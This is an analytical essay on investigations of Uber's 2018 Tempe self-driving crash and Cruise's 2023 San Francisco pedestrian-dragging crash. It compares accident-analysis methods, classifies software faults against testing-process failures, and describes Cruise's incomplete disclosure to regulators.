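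The comparison also shows how much these methods depend on the facts available. Stanton and colleagues worked from the NTSB's short preliminary report and from news stories. They wrote that the road had no lighting and recommended better lighting, but the NTSB later reported that five of the six nearby street lights were working. They also thought that Uber's software had called for Volvo's automatic braking and got no response, but the software had suppressed its own braking. They concluded from their CAST analysis that the failures were mainly of control rather than feedback. The shorter version above gives feedback more weight, largely because the final report disclosed how rarely Uber's supervisors had looked at the video.

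Macrae, writing in *Risk Analysis*, had that report and much else. He analysed 48 public documents: 18 from the federal investigation, seven from Uber or reviewers it had hired, and 23 press reports. He labelled everything in them that seemed relevant to the crash, compared the labels, and grouped them until they accounted for the failures described. The result was 24 patterns of failure from five sources:

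- structural: parts of the system depended on one another, so that each change of label also disrupted the prediction of Herzberg's path
- organisational: supervision, safety expertise and regulation were weak or missing
- technological: the car's abilities had limits, some of which Uber had built in
- epistemic: Uber did not learn enough from its tests, in which operators regularly met jaywalkers
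- cultural: beliefs and commercial pressures shaped what the company paid attention to

Macrae went further than the NTSB in explaining where the culture came from. He described a company that feared it would not survive if competitors reached the market first, and that valued miles driven and a smooth ride. He linked the pursuit of miles to the removal of the second operator, and the wish for a smooth ride to the limits on emergency braking. These links are plausible, but the evidence for them comes largely from journalists' interviews with current and former staff, so they are less certain than the timings in the car's log.

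Macrae called his framework provisional, and a single crash can't show which of the 24 patterns matter most. Other developers may have had the same commercial fears and gaps in supervision without killing anyone. Researchers would have to compare companies with and without a pattern to find out whether it raises the risk.

The three accounts differ most clearly on Herzberg's role. The NTSB listed her crossing the road as a contributing factor. Stanton and colleagues also included it, and advised pedestrians to use crossings and avoid drugs. Macrae treated a person crossing the road as a minor disruption that the system had allowed to grow into an emergency. His approach is the most useful for a developer, because people will keep crossing in the wrong place despite advice not to.

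### A model of responsibility

These methods don't determine who is responsible for the crash. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) separates four meanings of "responsible". Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job. Causal responsibility means having helped to cause something. Legal responsibility is liability to punishment, compensation or a court order, and moral responsibility is deserving praise or blame. An actor may have one kind without the others. Uber's software, for example, helped to cause Herzberg's death, but software can't be legally or morally responsible.

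Ryan and colleagues drew two diagrams of the Tempe crash. The first linked each actor to its tasks before the crash, such as analysing risks or watching for collisions. For the second, they used a list of prompts, including "missing", "late", "insufficient" and "overloaded", to describe how each task had gone wrong. They labelled the software's collision warning late and Uber's risk analysis insufficient. The second diagram shows how failures in other actors' tasks added to the operator's burden.

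They also listed eight of the investigation's findings, with the duties and legal consequences attached to each. All but one, the emergency response, had contributed to the crash. Four of those seven were Uber's, and no court had tested the company's liability for any of them. Only Vasquez, who had pleaded guilty to endangerment, had incurred legal liability. Ryan and colleagues worry that the human operator of an automated system can become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for machine behaviour they neither created nor fully understood. That description fits Vasquez only in part, because her job was to watch the road and she could have done so.

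Ryan and colleagues held Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture but only causally responsible for its inadequate risk analysis, because commercial pressure may have meant the analysis was not a free choice. This second judgement is hard to accept, because the actor in their diagram is the company, and much of the pressure came from its own ambitions and managers. Pressure from above might excuse an individual engineer, but not the company as a whole. They acknowledge that such judgements may be highly subjective and that the method needs clearer criteria for them.

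### Where to stop, and who answers

One objection to systemic methods is that they have no natural stopping point. Uber's poor supervision came from its safety culture, the culture came partly from a race to market, and the race had causes of its own. A related objection is that if everyone from the operator to the federal government contributed to the death, nobody in particular may have to answer for it.

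Stanton and colleagues partly concede the first objection. The analyst decides which actors to include in an AcciMap, and there is little evidence on whether two analysts would produce the same one. But the NTSB also had to choose where to stop when it named a probable cause. It traced Uber's shortcomings to the company's safety culture and went no further.

A more practical limit, drawn from CAST, is to stop at the last controller that had the power to reduce the hazard. That would include Arizona, because it could have set conditions for testing, but not competition in general, because nobody controls it. The rule still allows a long list. The 21 recommendations from the AcciMap are not ranked by priority, and several, such as developing new laws on vehicle automation, are not addressed to any particular body. The NTSB made only six and addressed each to a named organisation, so others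 can check later who complied.

Stanton and colleagues would combine the maps of many crashes and address the most common causes first. This requires every analyst to use the same categories, which AcciMap does not supply. In the RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019), Stanton recommended AcciMap for a British project on investigating road collisions. Stanton then turned to developing the categories in *Road Collision Investigation Project* (2022). Britain has around 1,700 road deaths a year, so there are plenty of ordinary crashes to combine, but fatal crashes caused by automated vehicles are still far too rare for this approach to work.

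The Tempe crash gives little reason to fear that a wide analysis of causes will weaken accountability. The NTSB attributed the crash partly to a company, a pedestrian and a state, but prosecutors still charged the operator. Macrae argues for separating investigation from blame, as aviation does, so that investigators can explain a mistake without excusing it. Federal law keeps the NTSB's reports out of civil suits for much the same reason.

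Separating safety investigations from questions of blame works only if another body decides who was legally responsible. Uber faced no charges and settled with Herzberg's family, so no court examined its part in her death. Ryan and colleagues consider the settlement a missed opportunity to test civil liability for automated driving systems.

They also ran into the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of working out who is responsible when many people contribute to a decision. Public documents didn't name the people behind Uber's choices, so the diagrams show the company as a single actor. The objection is strongest here, because a box with a company's name on it can hide the individuals who had a choice. An analysis can avoid this by recording who had the authority to make each decision and what that person knew. The NTSB did some of this when it reported that Uber had also put its head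 of operations in charge of safety, although he had no experience managing safety.

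## Separating software faults from failures of the testing process

Seven weeks after the Tempe crash, Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona*, relayed a news report that Uber blamed a fault in the software that determined whether the car should avoid an object. The car had detected Elaine Herzberg, but the software did not classify her as needing an immediate response. The NTSB's later findings indicate that Uber had designed the software to do most of what it did wrong that night, so the failure was not mainly a programming slip that another programmer could correct, as the news report may suggest.

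A software fault, in the broad sense, is any code or design choice that made the car act wrongly, even if it matched the specification (the description of what the software is supposed to do). A testing-process failure is a weakness in how the developer assesses, tests or supervises its system that lets software faults endanger the public. Repairing the fault makes the same crash less likely, and repairing the process should also prevent crashes nobody has anticipated.

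### Four things people call a bug

Engineers and journalists use "bug" for at least four things:

- Coding error: the code departs from its specification. Engineers might set a braking limit of 7 m/s², for example, and a mistake in the units might produce a limit of 5.
- Missing requirement: the code follows the specification, but the specification omits something the car will meet on the road.
- Performance limit: the specification is sound, but the sensors or the classifier can't do what it demands every time. The research system that stopped behind a red truck because it looked a little like a traffic light had reached such a limit.
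- Deliberate trade-off: the designers knew that a choice carried a risk and accepted it to avoid a different one.

The distinction is useful because different kinds of fault need different tests. Comparing the code with its specification exposes coding errors but not missing requirements, because tests written from the specification have the same gaps. To find those gaps, developers need other sources, such as driving logs or the people who ride in the cars. Performance limits have to be measured, since no classifier is always right and developers need to know how often it is wrong, and about what. A trade-off may pass every test its designers write, so somebody has to check the assumption behind it.

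### Sorting the Tempe faults

The software's behaviour matched the rules that Uber described to investigators, so the published evidence shows no coding error. This is only moderately reassuring, because the NTSB published neither the specification nor any code, and without them outsiders could not easily have spotted an error that looked like an intended rule.

The changing labels reflected a limit in the performance of Uber's software, which was supposed to recognise pedestrians but failed to recognise this one. The NTSB called identifying objects a challenging task for any automated driving system.

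The clearest example of a missing requirement is that the software did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. The software also discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. This was probably another missing requirement, since Uber seems not to have required the software to carry its predictions over to the new label. It might instead have been a trade-off, if engineers had a reason to distrust the history of an object that the software had just relabelled. No published document gives Uber's reason for discarding the history or explains why the software held back braking without alerting the operator.

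The one-second delay, the limits on braking and the rule against braking hard just to soften an impact were trade-offs that Uber made at least partly to avoid reacting violently to false alarms. Treating unknown objects as stationary may have been another. In November 2018, Business Insider reported that, according to engineers, the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for moving obstacles and stopped the car. An Uber spokesperson denied this, saying the cars stopped for real branches. If the engineers were right, Uber had an obvious reason to make its software react less to things it could not identify.

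Only the changing labels, then, were something that Uber had not designed. But the categories depend on what people knew as well as on the code. A missing requirement becomes a trade-off once somebody notices the gap and decides to leave it, so an investigator can't finish the classification by studying the software. Four questions about each fault help to connect it with the process that let it through:

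1. Did the developer know about the fault, or could it have foreseen it?
2. Which test should have exposed it?
3. What was supposed to prevent harm if it occurred on the road?
4. Would another fault of the same kind also have reached the road?

### What Uber knew or could have foreseen

Uber knew about jaywalkers, because it trained its operators to look out for them. The NTSB wrote in one part of its report that operators encountered jaywalkers "routinely" and in another that they did so "occasionally". Either frequency would have been reason enough to include jaywalkers in the specification.

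The fleet's logs probably contained examples of people crossing the same stretch of road. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day along about 500 feet of North Mill Avenue near the crash site, although a musical event nearby probably raised the number. If only one in ten of them crossed the road, each took 12 seconds, and a passing car had them in sensor range for six seconds, a car would have met somebody crossing on about 0.14% of its passes, or about 70 times over the fleet's roughly 50,000 trips. This is the author's estimate and could easily be several times too high, but even a handful of encounters would have given Uber's engineers examples to study.

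The local crash record listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that stretch in ten years, perhaps because drivers had noticed people crossing and slowed down. A developer that looked only at past crashes would have missed a hazard that human drivers dealt with every day.

A simple calculation could have revealed the weakness in Uber's emergency rules. At 43 mph, a car limited to 7 m/s² of braking and a jerk of 5 m/s³ needs about 40 metres to stop. If the software recognised a stationary obstacle slightly closer than that, it declared an emergency and held back braking for a second, while the car travelled another 19 metres. Stopping in the remaining 20 metres would take more than 9 m/s², which is above the limit, so the software would sound an alert and slow down gently. It therefore could not brake hard in a real emergency unless the obstacle moved or the software found a way round it.

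Uber's engineers understood that this left emergencies to the operator. Business Insider quoted a November 2017 email in which several of them said they were suppressing emergency manoeuvres because they thought sudden braking or swerving was itself dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. A few weeks later they restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not to brake hard. The email appears to describe how the one-second delay began, and it supports what Uber later told the NTSB about false alarms.

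The engineers' concern was reasonable, and the NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre could make technical sense in an unfinished system. But the one-second delay was much shorter than the 2.5 seconds road designers allow for a driver to react. Without an alert, it could help only an operator who had already seen the danger.

There is much less evidence that anyone at Uber had noticed the problem with tracking history. Employees told Business Insider that engineers knew the software had trouble predicting the paths of many objects, including pedestrians, but the article does not mention tracking history as a cause.

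### The tests that should have exposed the faults

Uber already had most of the equipment for a useful test, including the motorised dummies it used to train operators. The NTSB does not report whether Uber also tested the software with them. A short test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk might have shown that the software kept reclassifying the object, discarded its tracking history each time, and did not expect pedestrians to cross there.

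Driving on public roads is a poor way to find such faults, because when a good operator brakes for a jaywalker, for example, nobody sees what the software would have done. Engineers can find out afterwards by replaying the sensor data in a simulator without the operator's braking. But one employee told Business Insider that Uber's simulation before the crash was "almost nonexistent", and others said that each project team tested on the track in its own way, with nobody in overall charge. Uber had begun to address the lack of simulation by hiring a respected simulation engineer in February 2018, the month before the crash.

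These employees were anonymous and spoke after Herzberg's death, when everyone knew that the testing had failed. But Uber's internal audit supports their accounts. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the audit recommended that Uber "consistently" require software to pass track tests and offline tests before it went on the road. It also recommended guidelines on how, when and where to use public roads. These recommendations suggest that Uber had not already been doing this. In December 2018 Business Insider reported that Uber no longer allowed cars on public roads to use features that had failed on the track.

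The new track tests covered ordinary hazards. In the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018), Noah Zych, Uber's head of system safety, gave the examples of a vehicle pulling out at the last moment and a bicycle running a stop sign, both of which any experienced driver could have suggested before the crash.

Uber did not test its operators to see whether the assumption behind the one-second delay was safe. It could have measured how quickly they took over on a closed course, without an alert, after an uneventful hour.

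### One safeguard for every fault

Uber relied on the operator to correct whatever the software got wrong. It required her to keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. Because she was the safeguard against every software fault, a single lapse could expose the public to all of them. Uber had access to other safeguards but had switched off, removed or neglected them.

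Volvo's automatic emergency braking was the most independent safeguard because it did not use Uber's classifier, so losing the tracking history would not have affected it. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for switching it off. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so each system might misread the other's signals, and the brake module could not prioritize between conflicting commands. These were real engineering problems, but the companies had solved them by the time testing resumed in December 2018. Uber could presumably have solved them earlier if it had been willing to spend the time and money.

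Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision-avoidance system without fully replacing it. The NTSB found that Uber's own system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions.

The second operator sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, recording unusual events and following the car's path. In September and October 2017, Uber gave this work to the driver, who did it on a simpler tablet. Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to put more test vehicles on the road. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the same two operators could now cover twice as many miles.

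A second operator in the next seat would have made it much harder for Vasquez to spend a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB regarded this person partly as a reminder to the driver of her job. In Uber's defence, the second operator's main job was taking notes rather than braking, and somebody looking at a laptop might have missed Herzberg too. The extra work on the tablet also can't explain this crash, because Vasquez did not touch the tablet in the last 19 minutes.

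Reviewing the video would have been the easiest safeguard. Uber's Tempe site had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, so watching five minutes of video of each operator every week would have taken each supervisor about 80 minutes. If Vasquez had behaved on earlier trips as she did on the last one, a supervisor would almost certainly have caught her within a few such reviews. Nobody knows whether she had, because investigators found no sign that Uber had ever looked at her recordings.

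Uber didn't enforce its phone rule consistently either. Its written policy made any handling of a phone at the wheel a critical infraction, punishable by dismissal. Yet Uber kept and retrained nine of the 18 operators it caught. It also recorded video checks only when they uncovered an infraction, so it could not tell the NTSB how many checks it had made.

The order of these decisions made them more dangerous. Uber moved to a single operator in autumn 2017, and the engineers' email about suppressing emergency manoeuvres followed in November. Within about two months, the company had removed one of the two people in the car and made the other responsible for every emergency stop. Either decision might have been defensible alone, but somebody needed to consider them together.

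It isn't clear that anyone at Uber had that job. The self-driving division had a technical system-safety team, but no operational safety division or formal safety plan. The head of operations, who was also the safety manager, therefore had to judge the risk of a staffing change that helped his own department run more cars. One engineer told Business Insider that teams sometimes did not know that another team had disabled a feature, or that a feature had failed on the track.

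Brad Templeton argues in 4brad's *Uber declares itself devoted to safety* that outsiders should judge how a developer supervises its test cars. No developer has a perfect car, he says, so to return to the road Uber needed to show that it had a very good system of safety drivers, one that allowed for their mistakes as well as the software's. This is a sensible rule for granting permission to test, but it treats the drivers and the software as more separate than they are. The software's design determines how much warning safety drivers get and how often they have to act.

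### Whether the next fault would also have reached the road

An investigator who suspects that the process failed can test this by looking for other faults of the same kind. If Uber's process failed to catch one missing requirement, it probably failed to catch others.

Business Insider's sources described some possible software faults. The software did not always respond properly when something partly blocked the car's lane. It also had trouble detecting things within a couple of metres, and one developer worried that the car would kill a toddler in a car park. The NTSB's factual report on the software gives some support to the account of poor close-range detection, because it says the car's close-range cameras and ultrasonic sensors were not in use at the time of the crash. Their absence did not contribute to Herzberg's death, since the radar detected her from 350 feet away. Uber may have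 had a good reason for leaving them off, but a child standing near the bumper would have depended on the operator to stop the car, as Herzberg did.

The table lists an immediate repair and a process repair for each fault or missing safeguard. Uber later made most of the immediate repairs. The process repairs are the author's suggestions, though some resemble the recommendations of Uber's internal audit.

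| Fault or missing safeguard | Immediate repair | Process repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable labels for a person pushing a bicycle | Train the classifier on more such people | Measure error rates for each type of road user and set a minimum standard for road testing |
| Tracking history lost when the label changed | Keep the history | Feed the prediction software wrong and changing labels on purpose |
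| No crossing goal away from crosswalks | Add the goal | Compare the hazards operators meet with the specification, and test each one on the track |
| One-second delay with no alert | Remove the delay | Measure how fast operators respond before relying on them |
| No hard braking to soften a crash | Allow it | Have people outside the development team review every limit on emergency braking |
| Volvo's braking switched off | Change the radar frequencies and set priorities between brake commands | Keep each safeguard until tests show that its replacement is as good |
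| One operator, rarely checked | Add a second operator and a camera that detects inattention | Review video on a fixed schedule and record every check, including those that find nothing |

The tests in the right-hand column would also have caught problems unrelated to this crash. For example, testing with wrong labels would show how the software handled a wheelchair or a shopping trolley it had mistaken for something else. Keeping the tracking history might help in those cases too, but it would have to be tested to find out.

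### Warnings and pressures inside Uber

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed the head of the self-driving division, its vice president of software and five other executives and lawyers. The Information, which published the email that December, reported that he considered the software dangerous and the operators poorly trained. He also complained that Uber did not always dismiss operators who made repeated mistakes. Fortune (2018) quoted him as writing that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that the division needed to work on a culture "rooted in safety".

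According to Smart Cities Dive, Miller wrote that the cars were hitting things every 15,000 miles and that operators had to take over every one to three miles. He said Uber had not promptly investigated several incidents, including one in which a car drove on the sidewalk. He wanted two operators in each car and thought Uber could cut the fleet by as much as 85%.

Miller's collision figure is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's. At one collision every 15,000 miles, the fleet's 50,000 trips round the 11.2-mile Tempe loop would alone have produced about 37 collisions. The NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents for all Uber's routes over 18 months, and the Uber car hit something in only two of them. In one it hit a bent bollard, and in the other it hit a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming one. Miller may have counted minor knocks or crashes with a human driving, since the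 NTSB's list covers only cars in autonomous mode.

His figure for takeovers is hard to reconcile with complacency, which develops when automation seldom fails. Software that needs help every one to three miles fails often. Conditions on the Tempe loop may have been easier than elsewhere. Vasquez's car had driven itself for 19 minutes before the crash without her taking over.

Nobody could have rebuilt the test programme in the five days between Miller's email and the crash, so the email does not show that Uber's leaders had long ignored him. It is valuable because he described weak supervision of operators without the benefit of hindsight. Business Insider also reported that a lead safety driver emailed the head of the division a couple of days before the crash, complaining mainly about the loss of the second operator. The two outlets may be describing the same message, so it would be unwise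 to count two warnings.

The division's leaders were also under commercial pressure, as they feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close the division. According to Business Insider, they planned to take him for a ride in about April 2018 and to hold a big public demonstration at the end of the year. In November 2017 a product manager circulated a target for the demonstration of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. Two days later, the engineers sent their email about suppressing emergency manoeuvres.

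The timing suggests that a smoother ride may have been a motive, and fewer sudden stops would have provided one. But the engineers gave safety as their reason, and other drivers had repeatedly run into the back of Uber's cars. Both were reasons to reduce sudden stops, so the email can't show which mattered more.

The evidence about incentives is firmer because some of it comes from Uber. Business Insider's sources complained of bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, which Uber said had gone to only a few people and no longer existed. But Uber acknowledged in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". A company that judges its software by the miles it drives without human help gives operators a reason not to take over. This fits Macrae's view that the pursuit of miles encouraged Uber to remove the second operator.

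### Hindsight

An objection to this is that any fault that causes a crash on a public road has got through the developer's testing. If that were enough to prove a process failure, every such fault would count as one, and investigators couldn't use the term to distinguish one fault from another.

The objection is right that a software fault doesn't by itself show that the testing process failed. Even a good process lets some faults through, and a company that tests an unfinished system on public roads expects to find new ones there. Warnings are also easy to find after a death. Uber's software managers heard about hundreds of problems every week, according to Business Insider, and most of those problems presumably never hurt anyone. To show that managers should have acted on one warning, an investigator has to explain how it differed from the others at the time.

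A crash can happen without a failure of the testing process. Suppose Uber had listed jaywalkers as a hazard, tested the software against them on a track and measured how often it misread them. Suppose it had also left Volvo's braking on, put two people in the car and checked them regularly. If the car had still hit someone because of a rare combination of sensor error and brake failure, the software or hardware would need repair, but blaming the process would be unfair without further evidence.

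Several kinds of evidence can separate software faults from failures of the testing process. The best are records from before the crash, such as training materials, hazard lists, disciplinary files and emails, because the people who wrote them didn't know the outcome. Investigators can also ask how much work a check would have taken. It is reasonable to expect a developer to review 80 minutes of video a week, but not to run every conceivable test. Investigators can also give the old specification and a description of the route to engineers who know nothing about the crash, and ask them to list what might go wrong. If most of them list a person crossing away from a crosswalk, that hazard was foreseeable, but if hardly any mention that the software could erase an object's history when its label changes, that fault was much harder to foresee.

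By these standards, some of the evidence against Uber's process is strong because it does not depend on hindsight. The training course proves that Uber knew about jaywalkers, and its disciplinary records prove that it knew operators used their phones. The engineers' email shows that the company had deliberately left emergencies to the operator, and a simple calculation would have shown how little time that gave her. The misclassification itself is weak evidence because every classifier makes mistakes, though Uber should have planned for them.

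The lost tracking history is the hardest to judge. Good engineers might have overlooked it, and no published document shows that anyone at Uber had noticed. Running the old software over recordings of earlier jaywalkers would show whether the problem had appeared before, but Uber had the recordings and the NTSB doesn't mention such a test. According to the NTSB's factual report, Uber had planned some of its technical and operational changes before the crash, but the report doesn't identify which ones. If keeping the history was one of them, Uber knew about the weakness and continued to test at 45 mph.

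## The company's own investigation and what it discloses

A developer has urgent work to do before any outside investigator arrives. In the first minutes, somebody has to get help for the injured and make sure the car stays still. In the first hours, the company has to save the car's data, decide whether the rest of its fleet should keep driving, and tell the authorities. Over the following weeks, its engineers look for the cause, and it may hire outsiders to check their work or examine the company's conduct.

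Uber stopped all its self-driving tests on public roads straight after the Tempe crash, before Arizona suspended them. It then ran an internal safety review and commissioned an external one.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), kept its fleet running after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent looked for the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024) combined the reports' timelines and drew several conclusions that the two firms had not.

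### The San Francisco crash

The pedestrian survived, with severe injuries. At about 9:29 pm she began crossing 5th Street at Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. An empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan had just started across the junction side by side on a green light. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver, whom police considered the most at fault, fled.

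| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | About 15 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Software orders braking and steering |
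| 0 | 18.6 | Cruise car hits her |
| 0.23 | – | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | – | It moves off again, dragging her |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

### Whether the car could have avoided her

The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. Nearly five seconds before the car reached her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding. But it checked only whether either would get in the car's way, not whether they might hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the software detected her only intermittently.

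Exponent calculated that the car could have stopped short of her if the software had ordered full braking when she landed in its lane. The software gave that order about half a second later, and the car slowed by only 0.5 mph before impact. No system reacts instantly, so it is fairer to measure the available time from the Nissan's collision, which one of the car's cameras recorded. By that measure, the software had 2.1 seconds to order the braking.

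The author estimates from the logged speeds that the car was about 23 metres from the point of impact when the Nissan hit her. It could have stopped in that distance by braking gently, at 1.3 m/s² immediately or at 2 m/s² after a one-second delay. Software that slowed the car whenever it detected a person being hit in the next lane would probably have avoided her.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for braking, and compared these with the 2.9 seconds available. This seems to repeat the NTSB's mistake in Tempe of subtracting the whole braking time from the time available. Exponent calculated that braking had to begin 0.78 seconds before impact. A driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision in 2 seconds would have braked just in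 time, but one who took 3 seconds would have hit her before braking. Exponent's conclusion is therefore right for most drivers in its range of reaction times, but not for the quickest.

Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up earlier, while the woman was crossing its lane. It more than doubled its speed because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or take any other action needed for the pedestrian's safety. It is arguable whether the car broke that law, since she did clear its lane in time, but a slower car would have had more time to respond when she came back.

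### Why the car moved again

The second movement had a different cause from the first impact. Exponent traced it through these steps:

1. After detecting a collision, the software had to work out which side of the car had made contact. It relied on the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before impact.
2. The woman was on the ground close to the car, where its lidar could see little of her except one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software's position for her was therefore wrong, and it placed the impact on the side of the car instead of the front.
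3. The software treated a side impact as less severe. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact made the car pull over to the edge of the road.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the rule. But its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software did not accept the place as a suitable one to stop.
5. The car set off again about 0.05 seconds after stopping, without waiting for a remote operator to look.

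Exponent said the root cause was that the car mistook the collision for a side impact, and called the map error a contributing factor. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still. Koopman objects that maps will always contain some errors, so a car's behaviour after a collision should not depend on a perfect map.

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left of the car throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. Her body resisted the car's motion, which made one rear wheel turn differently from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a fault in the car and stopped it. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

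Misclassification, which was central to the Tempe crash, did not contribute to this second movement. After a collision, Cruise's software treated everything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable person. This rule was more cautious than Uber's, which largely ignored unknown objects outside the car's path, but it could protect her only if the software also determined where she was.

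### The hazard missing from the design

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. But the software was at fault in a broader sense, because its design did not account for a person trapped where the sensors could hardly detect them. The obvious precaution was to keep the car stopped after any impact with a possible pedestrian until somebody had checked. Exponent acknowledged that an alert human driver would have felt the impact and investigated before driving on.

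Engineers call a stable stop, such as one at the roadside, a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, such a stop does not always carry the least possible risk. Moving the car out of traffic is usually sensible after a breakdown, but dangerous after a collision if somebody may be under it.

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have made its cars quick to pull over because the city had complained about stalled robotaxis blocking traffic and emergency crews. This is plausible, but nobody outside the company can check it, because Cruise's reasons for its pull-over rules are blacked out in the published version of Exponent's review. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, notes that the published evidence does not settle whether Cruise had considered a trapped pedestrian and accepted the risk or nobody had thought of it. The fault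 would be a deliberate trade-off in the first case and a missing requirement in the second.

Cruise had also not planned for the way she entered the lane. In internal messages, staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a sequence "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was unusual, but when somebody nearby is hit, a car can slow down without predicting where that person will land.

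### What Cruise's staff knew, and when

Remote operators in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging her. They connected too late to prevent the movement, which had begun three seconds earlier, but they may have been the first to know about it. According to a colleague's notes from the following week, one operator saw her thrown onto the hood and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over.

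Nobody at Cruise or its contractors seems to have called the emergency services. A bystander called them two minutes after the crash. Cruise's incident team still classed the collision as minor twenty minutes after the crash, and took two hours to raise it to the most serious level.

A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car and took more than 100 photographs and videos. Somebody told him to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead of posting them on the usual channel, which he believed was to protect the woman's privacy. The files reached the company's database at 2:23 am. The full 45-second video from the car had been ready since 2:14 am, but Cruise's system didn't notify staff until all the car's data had arrived, at 6:28 am.

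Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, used the remote-assistance data to work out what had happened. At 3:45 am he posted a message in a channel with 77 employees. At 6:00 more than 100 people attended a meeting about the crash, and at 6:45 senior leaders discussed the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew about the dragging on the night of the crash, apart from what the contractor's photographs showed. The finding refers to employees, but the remote operators and the people at the scene were contractors, a distinction Koopman warns readers could easily miss. A company that relies on contractors to watch its cars needs to find out quickly what they have seen, and Cruise did not interview its remote operators until 10 October.

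Cruise's engineers and safety staff also asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. Cruise counted the crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. That record could help estimate how often such crashes might happen, but not how the cars would behave in the next one. Cruise already knew that its cars might drive off with somebody underneath, but it continued driverless service for another three weeks.

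### The failure to disclose the dragging

The first news reports wrongly left out the Nissan and blamed Cruise alone. Cruise could disprove this with a 14-second video that ended before the dragging, and correcting the story became its main concern.

After the 6:45 meeting, senior leaders knew the car had dragged the pedestrian but decided not to correct the company's public statement. The communications team kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian" and showing them a video that ended at the impact. One employee wrote that the leaders were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, after hearing about it from a local politician.

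Cruise briefed several public bodies on 3 October. It planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions, so nobody set out to explain the dragging.

| Public body | What happened | Whether officials learned of the dragging that day |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Cruise played the full video over a poor connection | An adviser reportedly noticed the car move again but did not ask about dragging |
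| NHTSA | Video kept failing; Wood also paused it at the impact and did not restart it | Not in the meeting, but Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Most Cruise staff recalled showing the full video; the DMV said the footage ended at the first stop | No |
| Public Utilities Commission | Telephone call; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered to show the video | No |
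| City transport, police and fire agencies | Cruise played the full video as many as six times | Yes, because officials noticed it and asked |

Cruise staff preparing for the NHTSA meeting had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue". In the meeting, Wood said that the last thing anyone would want was to move the car with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably explaining why rescuers had wanted the car kept still, but he did not add that it had already moved.

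Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, although the Standing General Order calls for details of what happened after a crash. A paralegal drafted both reports. Quinn Emanuel blamed the omission partly on weak legal supervision, but Koopman notes that a deputy general counsel and the communications director had approved the first report. Cruise added the dragging to its third report, in November, after GM urged it to give a fuller account.

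The DMV asked for the full video on 10 October. Three days later, Cruise showed it a longer compilation that lacked the front camera angles with the clearest view of the dragging. Officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the original the same day. Cruise then argued that the DMV had already seen the full video. A search of Wood's computer could not establish which video he had played, but the dispute has limited importance because Cruise's representatives could simply have told the DMV about the dragging.

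### The consequences, and the question of intent

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved and that Cruise's silence had hindered the department's work. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. It soon paused driverless service in every city, and on 2 November it filed a recall covering 950 vehicles.

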